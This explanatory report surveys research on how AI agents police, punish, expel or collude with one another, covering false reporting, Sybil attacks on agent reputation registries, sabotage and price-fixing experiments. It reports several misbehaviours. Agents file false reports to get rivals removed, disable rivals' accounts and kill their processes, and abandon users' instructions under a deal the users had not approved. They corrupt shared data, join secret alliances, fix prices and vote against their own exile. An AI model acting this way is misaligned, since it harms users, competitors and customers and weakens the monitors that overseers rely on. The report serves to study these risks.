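RepuNet depends on agents giving honest accounts of one another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when some agents lie. They ran three simulations, each with written rules. Marketing agents competed for the votes of simulated social media users, chatbots competed in pairs to give the answer users preferred, and fishing agents shared a lake they could empty by overfishing. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

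Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code. This training did not involve marketing, chatbots or fishing, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely. They made other bad agents by instructing the model to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints or explicit orders to abuse the reports.

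At first the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the agents trained on bad data filed mostly false reports, and the platform removed rule-followers almost as fast as rule-breakers. Without being trained to do so, some bad agents reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors, and a few tried to recruit others to file reports.

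In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders. A marketing agent gains when any rival, honest or not, is removed, but a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those that take too many fish. A bad agent can therefore be a useful monitor where violations hurt it directly. But agents ordered to win at all costs filed so many false reports that the fishing group collapsed within three rounds.

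The next version checked reports before acting on them. A small language model examined the accused agent's recent actions, and the platform removed the agent only if the model found a clear violation. This improved the results in every setting, but a false accuser could try again every round without penalty. Ye and Steinhardt then tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. That stopped the most blatant abusers, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistaken report.

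Their preferred design keeps a reliability score for each agent, based on its earlier reports:

reliability = (2 + accurate reports) / (3 + accurate reports + penalty for false reports)

A new agent starts with a reliability score of two thirds. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and checks the target once that score reaches two thirds. A new agent can therefore trigger a check with a single report, while an agent with lower reliability must report the target repeatedly or have others report it too. After each check, the platform updates the reliability of every agent that contributed a report and resets the target's suspicion score.

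How fast the penalty grows makes a large difference. The table follows an agent that lies in one of every three reports:

| Penalty for false reports | Reliability after 9 reports | Reliability after 90 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 each | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 3 for the first, 6 for the second, 9 for the third, and so on | 0.30 | 0.04 |

An agent that lies in a third of its reports keeps its starting score indefinitely under the mildest penalty. Under a fixed triple penalty, its score falls and settles at 0.4, and under escalating penalties it keeps falling towards zero. To keep its starting score over 300 reports, the agent can file at most 100 false ones under the mildest penalty, 42 under the fixed triple penalty and 9 under the escalating one.

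Ye and Steinhardt measured how much better each method was than random removal at picking out agents that had broken the rules. A score of 1 is no better than chance. Against the agents trained on bad data, the results were:

| Method | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check every report and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
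| Reliability scores, equal penalties | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability scores, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. In eight of the 12, they also needed less checking than the method that examines every report. But removing false reporters worked much better against chatbots with explicit orders to abuse the system, scoring 6.83 compared with 1.83 for escalating penalties. A designer who expects blatant sabotage might therefore choose removal, but escalating penalties are safer if the designer doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

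The agents in this design accuse other agents, and a central platform checks the accusations and carries out the removals, so this is only partly a system of peer enforcement. The platform also gives an attacker a single target, since an agent that learned to fool the checking model could escape removal or get its rivals removed. Ye and Steinhardt did not test such an attack.

They also kept the population fixed, so no agent could come back under a new name. In an open system, an agent whose false reports had lowered its reliability to 0.04 could re-register and return to the starting score of 0.67. The platform could start newcomers lower, but then it would ignore more of their honest reports. Even from 0.67, one false report cuts a new agent's reliability to 0.33, and the agent then needs six accurate reports to recover. After two false reports, it needs 18.

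### Ostracism in peer-to-peer networks

Computer scientists studied how to exclude defectors without a central platform well before language-model agents existed. *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2009) models networks of simple programs that exchange information directly. The rules had to be ones that any member could check, such as a limit on file size.

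In this model, an agent can reach a partner only through a chain of neighbours, each of which can refuse to let it through. If an agent sends a forbidden file, the recipient knows at once and can send a signed record of the exchange to the agents along the chain. They can verify that the record is genuine because they helped make the connection. Each agent then decides for itself, without a vote, whether to block the offender and for how long. The offender is cut off once all its neighbours have blocked it.

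Refusing to carry an offender's traffic protects the group far more than just avoiding the offender. In a network of 100 agents, suppose ten are offenders and each agent has about ten neighbours. If each agent only avoids the offenders it knows about, every offender can still cheat every other agent once, for up to 990 violations in total. If all agents also refuse to carry traffic for the offenders they know about, each offender can cheat only about once per neighbour, and the maximum falls to about 100.

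Those limits require every agent to enforce the rules. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues also ran 552,960 simulations in which only 10%, 30% or 50% of agents enforced them. Raising the share of enforcers from 10% to 50% reduced the rate of violations by almost 18 percentage points. The rate was about 13 points higher in tree-like networks, where many chains pass through a few agents, than in networks with random links.

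Circulating evidence about offenders lowered the violation rate by only about a quarter of a point. Offenders were in the chains too, so they also received the records and learned which agents enforced the rules. They then avoided those agents and cheated the rest. In long simulations, sharing evidence slightly increased violations. Members of a foraging band could avoid this problem by talking about a bully in private, and Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues similarly suggest sending records only to trusted agents.

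The links in their model never change, so an offender cannot return with new neighbours. If it could, each new name would give it about ten more chances to cheat. They propose treating each new link as "high risk" at first. A newcomer could deal with the agent it had linked to, but could not reach that agent's neighbours until it had earned trust. An honest newcomer would therefore have few partners at first, and would wait longer for more if its first contacts were cautious.

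### Why identity is the weak point

An AI agent's owner can evade exclusion by renaming the agent or running thousands of copies that each begin with a clean record, which an outcast from a foraging band could not do. The owner can also replace the model behind a trusted name, so that the name's reputation reflects the behavior of a model no longer in use. Digital signatures can prove that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but they don't prevent one owner from holding many keys.

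In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to gain votes, ratings or influence. Suppose an agent has 20 honest ratings that average 60 out of 100, and customers deal only with agents rated 90 or higher. Its owner creates 60 false reviewers that each give it 100:

(20 × 60 + 60 × 100) / 80 = 90

The owner can use the same method against a competitor. If a rival has 20 ratings that average 95, then 12 false ratings of zero lower its average to 59. Using the median, the middle rating, instead of the average would stop one absurd rating from distorting the result, but 21 false ratings of 100 would outnumber the 20 honest ones and raise the agent's median to 100.

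This attack would cost very little on a system that agents already use. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents and recording feedback about them on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It launched in January 2026, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on three blockchains up to mid-May. The median fee per piece of feedback was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, the most expensive of the three, and about a quarter of a cent on Base, the cheapest, so sixty false ratings on Base would cost around 16 cents. The standard also doesn't cap ratings at 100, so a single rating of 690 would have the same effect as those sixty.

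The only built-in defence is that an agent's registered owner or operator may not rate it, and an owner can get around this by opening another account. To find such accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced where reviewers' first funds came from and flagged groups that shared a source:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
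| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

A shared source of funds does not prove fraud, since one company might fund several reviewers for legitimate reasons. A stronger reason for doubt is that almost none of the feedback included evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent it rated. The designers of ERC-8004 expected others to build systems that filter out unreliable reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such systems existed yet.

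### Making false identities harder to use

Registration alone does little to stop a Sybil attack. ERC-8004 gives each agent a permanent identifier, but anyone can register as many agents as they can pay for, and owners can transfer an identifier to someone else along with its ratings. Low fees make entry as easy for attackers as for honest newcomers. More than 170,000 agents had registered by mid-May 2026, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working service.

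To prevent duplicate accounts, some systems check a unique physical trait, such as a person's iris, or the person's place in a network of acquaintances. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that these checks don't work for AI agents, because agents have no body and cost almost nothing to duplicate. It suggests that identity could instead be based on, for example, fingerprints of the underlying model, statements from the agent's operator, or deposits. A model fingerprint would reveal that two agents run the same model, but many agents with unrelated owners also share a model. It would therefore be better at detecting that an agent's model has been swapped than at counting owners.

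A registry could accept ratings only from reviewers that had paid for a service. ERC-8004 already has an optional field for proof of payment. Making it compulsory would exclude ratings from honest agents that had used only free services, and an owner could still buy its own agent's services through a second account, losing only the fees.

Deposits make it expensive to run many identities. If every reviewer had to put down $5, the owner in the rating example would need $300 for its 60 false reviewers. But the owner will get the money back unless someone recognises the false ratings and confiscates it. An honest reviewer would also need $5, about seven times the 70 cents that the median agent on Base had received in payments. And a system that acts on false reports could confiscate an honest agent's deposit.

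A deposit must also be larger when the group catches fewer offenders. In the computing pool, modelled as a public goods game, an agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens gains 12 in that round. A deposit of slightly more than 12 outweighs that gain if the others always catch the agent. If they catch it only half the time, the deposit must exceed 24, which is more than the 20 tokens a newcomer has available.

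*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a way to limit the damage that false identities can do. It criticises systems in which an agent decides whether to pay based directly on a public reputation score, because nothing then limits how much money the agent might lose. In its design, agents set limits on how far they will trust the agents they know. Suppose honest agents are together willing to risk $50 on a particular agent. If that agent is malicious, it can create a thousand false partners that vouch for one another without limit, but the whole cluster still has only $50 of honest agents' trust to exploit. The drawback is that an honest newcomer has to find someone willing to take the first risk on it.

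The remaining option is to tie every agent to a named person or organisation that answers for its conduct. Reid and colleagues discuss linking each agent to a verified "principal" of this kind. The group could then give each principal one vote, however many agents it runs, and an expulsion would apply to all of those agents. The principal would also remain responsible after changing an agent's name or model.

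Payment companies are already building infrastructure that could support this. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets holders of certain bank cards authorise an agent to make purchases. The merchant and the banks can each recognise that an agent made the purchase, and a bank can identify the cardholder behind the agent.

Requiring each agent to have a named owner would be a small burden for established companies, but it would exclude people who have no bank account or registered business and those with good reasons to stay anonymous. Determined cheats could still set up shell companies, though this would cost them far more than a quarter of a cent. The group would also need banks or public registries to verify owners, so its power to exclude defectors would depend partly on outside institutions.

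## Do present AI agents punish and exclude defectors?

Present AI agents seldom punish or exclude defectors on their own initiative. They often notice that a member is lying or obstructing the work, but they mostly ignore that member or work around it. When they can pay to punish, many models prefer to reward instead, and some punish the members who contribute most. When they can vote to expel someone, they usually vote no once they know who it is. They do shut one another out in fights over a shared machine, though not to enforce any rule. Most of this evidence comes from small groups in artificial games, often with older models.

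### Rewards in place of punishment

Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents the choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people, between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a factor of 1.6. In the sanctioning group, members could spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token of punishment took three from its target, and each token of reward gave its target one. Here are the results for people and for seven of the nine model versions:

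| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Close to 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
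| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The best model contributed as much as people did, but people punished more than they rewarded and every model did the reverse. Deterring free-riding takes more tokens with rewards than with punishment. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. The other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment, and only when somebody free-rides. To offset it with rewards, they would have to give the agent 16 tokens in every round in which it contributed.

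The successful groups contained almost no free-riders, so they are weak evidence of how Llama or GPT-4o would respond to a persistent one. Agents also got new labels each round, so no one could track an offender from one round to the next.

The last four rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing in the group without sanctions "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability can undermine cooperation, but their results are mixed. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group and never free-rode. At high effort, it sometimes free-rode, but its average contribution was higher. The high-effort and o1-preview results each come from a single run.

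### Punishment that lowers contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that the option to punish slightly lowered agents' contributions. He used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in groups of four that played ten rounds with the usual factor of 1.6 and three-to-one penalties. With people, punishment raised the final-round contribution by about twelve tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. With the agents it fell at every size:

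| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

A positive number in the last column means that generous members received more punishment, as some people did in Muscat and Athens. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. Revenge is unlikely to explain the antisocial punishment of generous members, because the punishment an agent received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12).

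Teo suggests that the agents punish whoever stands out, because the pattern appears in the first round, before anyone has a grievance. This fits the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the whole game. He treats the results on who gets punished as provisional because they also changed with the wording of the prompt. His software also recorded any answer it could not read as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than he reported.

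Punishment could have failed even if it had been better targeted, because a penalty deters only agents that change their behaviour in response. Teo's agents seemed to settle on a contribution at the start and mostly stay with it. Their contributions stayed about the same or rose slightly during the public goods game, whereas people usually contribute less as the game goes on because they adjust to what others do.

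Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran almost the same game with a wider range of models, all open-weight (anyone can download and run them). Groups of four again played ten rounds. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison, in one case by about 10 of the 20 tokens.

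These agents punished often. In the median model, they bought punishment in 97% of runs, and the median spending was 2.5 tokens per agent per round. Each token spent destroyed three more, so punishment wasted 10 tokens per agent per round, when full cooperation is worth only 12 more than none. The models that spent the most also had the largest falls in contributions. The spending may have caused the falls, but agents may also have punished more because others were contributing less.

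Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished. Their agents contributed a fixed amount in every run, all 20 tokens for one model and 10 for the other, so none gave less than the rest. A population of near-copies may therefore appear tolerant only because no member has behaved differently.

### Leaving punishment to a manager

In *Internal vs. External*, six agents that wrote their own rules also avoided punishing one another. All six ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. In the public goods version, they had a practical reason not to punish, because an overseer eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds and paying to punish moved an agent closer to elimination.

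An automated search for good rules, run outside the game, did produce rules for peer punishment. The best set required agents to contribute all 10 of their tokens and to spend one token a round punishing a member that had contributed less. Groups under imposed rules of this kind scored 0.47 on a measure of output, survival and conflict, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own. Punishment may account for only part of the difference, since the rules also required full contributions.

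The researchers then lowered the factor to 0.75, so that every contributed token reduced the group's total wealth. The imposed rules still required agents to contribute and to punish those that did not. Groups under these rules now scored 0.48, while groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.54. Designers can evidently get agents to punish defectors by imposing a rule, but the agents may keep enforcing that rule after it has become harmful.

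Another approach gives one member the power to punish. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played 20 rounds, again with 20 tokens and a factor of 1.6. In some versions, a manager saw each member's contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment and another 10 on rewards. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. The study counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so giving one token counted the same as giving 20.

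Without a manager or any communication, Grok agents cooperated in 16% of cases and Qwen agents never did. With a manager, Grok's rate rose to 100% and Qwen's to between 56% and 76%. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to enforcement, but the groups with managers could also exchange messages. In a separate experiment, messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so most of the improvement may have come from communication.

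The figures also vary between experiments. Without a manager or messages, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another. Each condition had only five trials, so small differences mean little.

Peers sometimes contained a defector without being able to punish it. Four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, with no manager, kept cooperation at 99.5% through all 20 rounds. In mixed groups containing both Qwen and Grok, those two drifted towards contributing nothing by the end. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can absorb one defector but not two. Their results don't fully support this, because the mixed group with Qwen but not Grok also cooperated at least 9 percentage points less without its manager. Whether a group can contain a defector may depend on which models the other four members are.

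Groups with elected managers voted every five rounds, so they could in principle remove a bad one. Groups running a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, with the job passing between Grok and Claude. Some members voted against the incumbent, but they split their votes among several challengers. A group that is already cooperating has little reason to change its manager, so these results don't establish that agents would keep one that abused its power. They suggest that simple plurality votes are a weak safeguard, because the opposition has to agree on a candidate first.

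### Voting to expel a member

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested expulsion directly. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds. They wrote laws as short computer programs, previewed each law's effects, and passed or rejected it by majority vote. A law could limit catches, move money or permanently exile a member. The eight models included GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral Large 3.

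Each agent needed seven fish a round to survive. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could sustain a catch of only 28, enough for four agents. Unless the group had saved enough earlier, somebody had to leave or starve. Across this version and two milder ones, agents proposed 2,171 laws:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
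| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Agents proposed to exile a named member about 367 times and passed about six of those laws. Conditional exile laws did better, but only about seven of them passed, so Rehm ran a more controlled test. He took a law from one of the runs and varied only when it would remove a member. The share of votes in favour was 8% when the preview named a member who would be removed at once, and 55% when the removal lay in the future and the preview named nobody. Giving voters the full program did not close the gap, although most of them correctly described the removal in their own words.

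This suggests that a group of agents should agree on penalties before any member defects. In the computing pool, members would probably be more willing to accept a rule that expels any agent hiding spare hours than a motion to expel a particular agent. But voters who don't picture a particular agent being expelled may also accept a harsher rule than they otherwise would.

Agents protected themselves as well. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own exile laws 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern. Yet adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Telling voters that removal required due process lowered their approval more than telling them the exiled agent might die.

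Expulsion in this experiment was mainly a response to scarcity. When Rehm started the group with a reserve of 100 fish, agents almost stopped proposing exile and shared the reserve instead. Agents might be more willing to expel a member that had cheated than one that was merely surplus, so the 8% figure probably understates their willingness to exclude a proven defector.

Agents were much more willing to cut ties in RepuNet and to report one another in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. An agent can do either without winning a vote.

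### Noticing a liar or a saboteur

Agents can also exclude a liar by ignoring what it tells them. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, without seeing the routes itself. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, so it had to notice that one scout's reports kept contradicting the others'.

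Newer Claude models did better. Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on the route task stayed near 85% as the scout lied more, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The listener could discount the liar but could not warn anyone else or impose a penalty, so this is evidence of distrust, not enforcement. The setup also favoured the listener, because overlapping reports let it check every scout.

Teams under time pressure face a harder task. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), four GPT-5.4 mini agents cooked soup together in a video game over 720 episodes of 180 seconds each. In most episodes, one agent had secret instructions to cause trouble. One type of troublemaker promised to do one job and did another, a second took over its teammates' jobs, and a third left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables.

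The other agents addressed a correction to the right teammate in 88% to 97% of episodes, depending on the type of teammate. They were much less likely to say in the same message what had gone wrong, doing so in 61% of episodes with the promise-breaker and only 31% with the agent that misplaced ingredients, which did the most damage. Output clearly recovered after the team noticed the promise-breaker, but not after it noticed the misplaced ingredients.

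The team could not expel the promise-breaker, and complaints could not change its behaviour because the experiment had fixed it, so the other agents could only adapt. In almost half of the corrections about the promise-breaker, the speaker changed its own plan, usually to do the neglected job itself. The team kept making soup this way, but the cooperative agents did more work while the promise-breaker lost nothing.

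Heo and colleagues also tried to make the agents more suspicious by telling them to identify who was causing a breakdown. This helped against the most damaging culprit, but it reduced output by 37.5% in teams with no culprit, because agents spent time looking for someone to blame. If saboteurs are rare, constant suspicion could therefore reduce a group's output more than the saboteurs would.

A smaller experiment let the agents do more about a saboteur. The blog post *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes 11 runs in which six agents running GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out a scientific study together. In six of the runs, secret instructions tricked one agent, F, into distorting the results. The others always objected when they detected the distortion, but what they did next varied. One team left out F's data and submitted an incomplete study. In another, the coordinator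 wrote a program to undo F's changes, F wrote one to undo the coordinator's, and the two kept trying to outdo each other.

The outcome was worst when F was the auditor. It used its authority to insert errors into everyone's code and put them back each time its teammates removed them, and the final data were corrupted. When F was the analyst, it documented a distortion and defended it as good method, and the auditor accepted it. The teams rejected or overwrote F's work, but the post describes no attempt to remove F. Six runs with one model are too few to show how common these responses are, but they illustrate how much damage a defector can do from an enforcement role.

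### Locking out a rival

The agents that did exclude others were the three in Anthropic's experiment, which were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. In each four-hour run, all three used the same Claude model, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly killed a rival's processes, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

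Some runs ended when one agent shut the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the agents worked out that they had conflicting orders and agreed to stop. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those one agent had first locked the others out and later let them back in.

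When agents share no common rule, a lockout by the fastest agent is only a use of force. If a different agent had been faster, it would have locked out the first one instead. Under a rule against deleting other agents' work, the offender would be the same whoever acted first, and the rule would also apply to the enforcer. In these runs, the winning agent had often sabotaged the others too.

The same distinction would apply in the computing pool. If three agents cut off a fourth for hiding its spare hours, they would be enforcing a rule, provided all four had accepted it. An agent would be seizing the pool if it cut off the other three because it got administrator access first.

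In several Mythos 5 runs, the truce did create a rule. The agents agreed to test the program's speed in each programming language and let the fastest version win, and the losers then gave up control. If a loser had gone back on the deal, locking it out would have been enforcement. But the rule could be manipulated, and the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers also abandoned their users' instructions under a deal those users had not approved.

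### How much the results depend on the game

Small changes in a prompt can affect cooperation more than the option to punish does. Teo gave the same penalty four different names. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions averaged 10.7 tokens when he called the penalty "punishment" and 5.9 when he called it "points". That gap is more than twice the effect of adding a penalty under his standard wording. In a game where two agents chose whether to cooperate, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell from 85% to 27% when Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two choices in the prompt. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) compared English with Vietnamese and found that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

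Models were probably trained on text about these games, so they may repeat a familiar answer instead of working one out. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing. He changed the rules so that a refusal gave the second player 40 points, which made it sensible to refuse anything lower. Only one of the 12 models reliably did so. Another accepted every offer, even 10 points. An agent's choices in a well-known punishment game may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do at work.

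Some games also tell agents to look for a traitor or require them to expel someone. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), agents play Avalon, a game of hidden teams, and the prompt tells the good players to work out who the evil ones are. In an exclusion game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), every agent must name another to remove each round, whether or not anyone has misbehaved, and the players win once few enough of them remain. Games like these can test whether agents detect deception or agree on a target, but not whether they would enforce a rule unprompted.

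The payoffs are also artificial, since the tokens buy nothing and no owner loses money when an agent spends them on punishment. Seyedin and colleagues told agents to maximise their own earnings, while Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave them no goal, so the two experiments may measure different things. The groups had four to seven members, usually all running the same model. The experiments therefore did not test large mixed populations in which strangers meet once, where second-order free-riding would be hardest to prevent.

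For models released in 2026, the evidence is strongest on whether they notice misconduct and weakest on whether they punish it. GPT-5.4 mini usually identified the disruptive cook, and Mythos 5 coped well with the lying scout. The reluctance to exile a named member also appeared in a set of models that included GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen 3.5. The two 2026 experiments in which peer punishment failed to raise contributions used models from 2025 or earlier. None of these experiments replicates o1-mini's free-riding, or the preference for rewards over punishment, with a model from 2026.

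## Could agents that watch one another collude instead?

Agents that watch one another can also use what they see to collude. Members of a cartel, like members of a group that enforces a fair rule, must notice who breaks ranks, agree that this was an offence, and punish the offender. In experiments, AI agents have fixed prices, accepted secret alliances and protected a colleague whose work deserved to fail. Some have also reported cheating without being asked.

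### How policing holds a cartel together

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) summarises the conditions that help a cartel last. A cartel is more likely to last when it has few members who deal with one another repeatedly, all of them gain a lot from the arrangement, and newcomers find it hard to enter. It also helps if members can see one another's conduct and credibly punish a cheat, while regulators and other outsiders see little. All of these conditions except the lack of outside scrutiny would also help the four-agent computing pool enforce its rule on spare hours.

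Suppose the four companies also sell computing time to the public. An hour costs 10 to supply, and customers will pay up to 16. They buy 120 hours a day from whichever agent is cheapest, and divide their orders equally if prices are the same. Competition would push the price down towards 10. If the agents agree to charge 16 instead, their daily profits are:

| Situation | Agent that undercuts | Each of the others |
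|---|---|---|
| All four charge 16 | – | 180 |
| One charges 15, the others 16 | 600 | 0 |
| The others retaliate and the price falls to 10 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that undercuts the rest of its cartel gains 420 a day until the others respond, then loses 180 a day compared with staying in. If they respond the next day, three days of retaliation more than cancel its gain. If they take a week to notice, retaliation has to last 17 days to do the same. Better monitoring therefore makes the cartel more stable. While the cartel holds, customers pay 720 a day more than they would under competition.

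A price floor may even be easier to enforce than the pool's own rule. The loyal agents have already lost their customers, so retaliating costs them nothing at first, whereas a contributor in the public goods game pays to punish. A price floor also needs less interpretation. Members might disagree about which hours are "spare", but they can all see that a price of 15 is below 16.

### Agents that fixed prices

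In an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, three to eight agents competed in a similar market. Each had the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Agents without any direct channel watched a public board of listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

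Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreement is, because competing sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same price. Collusion keeps prices well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't say how high the agents' prices were. It also doesn't describe any agent that undercut the others and suffered for it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents readily form cartels, but not that they punish members who leave.

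Agents need little encouragement to collude. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on LessWrong, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. The agents were told how to send messages and that they could stay silent. All the models in the experiment formed cartels.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) studied whether LLM agents would join a secret alliance. In one of the games, a card game, players bluff and the next player can challenge the bluff, so players police one another's lies. An agent could accept either a private channel with one partner or a secret hint to both partners not to challenge each other. Agents were told that this was unfair to the other players, and they could refuse without penalty. Ten of 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

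Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But when the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. A model that refuses something labelled as unfair may therefore accept the same thing when it is described neutrally. Without instructions to win, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel.

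### When the watchers are copies

Agents that run the same model can act together without agreeing to, because each reaches the same decision separately. If every member defects at once, nobody is left to object. In an Anthropic writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings.

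Copies can also overlook the same offence. The ten-member committees in Alechina and colleagues' token scheme almost never publish a bad submission, but only if the monitors make mistakes independently. Suppose each monitor is wrong 10% of the time, and half of those mistakes come from a blind spot that all ten share. About 5% of bad submissions would then get past the whole committee, at least a hundred times as many as with independent mistakes, and adding more copies would not help.

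Even if one agent sees a problem, it may not persuade the rest. Anthropic had groups of four agents make choices, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models only 17% to 36%. An agent with evidence against a trusted colleague that the others lack could face the same difficulty.

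Using different models does not always solve the problem. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. When it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, those that ran the same model and learned from experience did worst, because they tended to make the same choices. But agents running different models also overloaded the resource more often than a simple baseline of identical agents. Johnson recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two charging stations, but diverse models that learn when there are five stations.

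The baseline agents shared a design, but each made its own random choice, with odds set to match the available capacity, so they did not all act at once as Anthropic's agents did. The result is better evidence for having agents decide independently than for using copies. Johnson's models were also tiny by current standards, and the agents had no rule to enforce.

### Reporting a cheat

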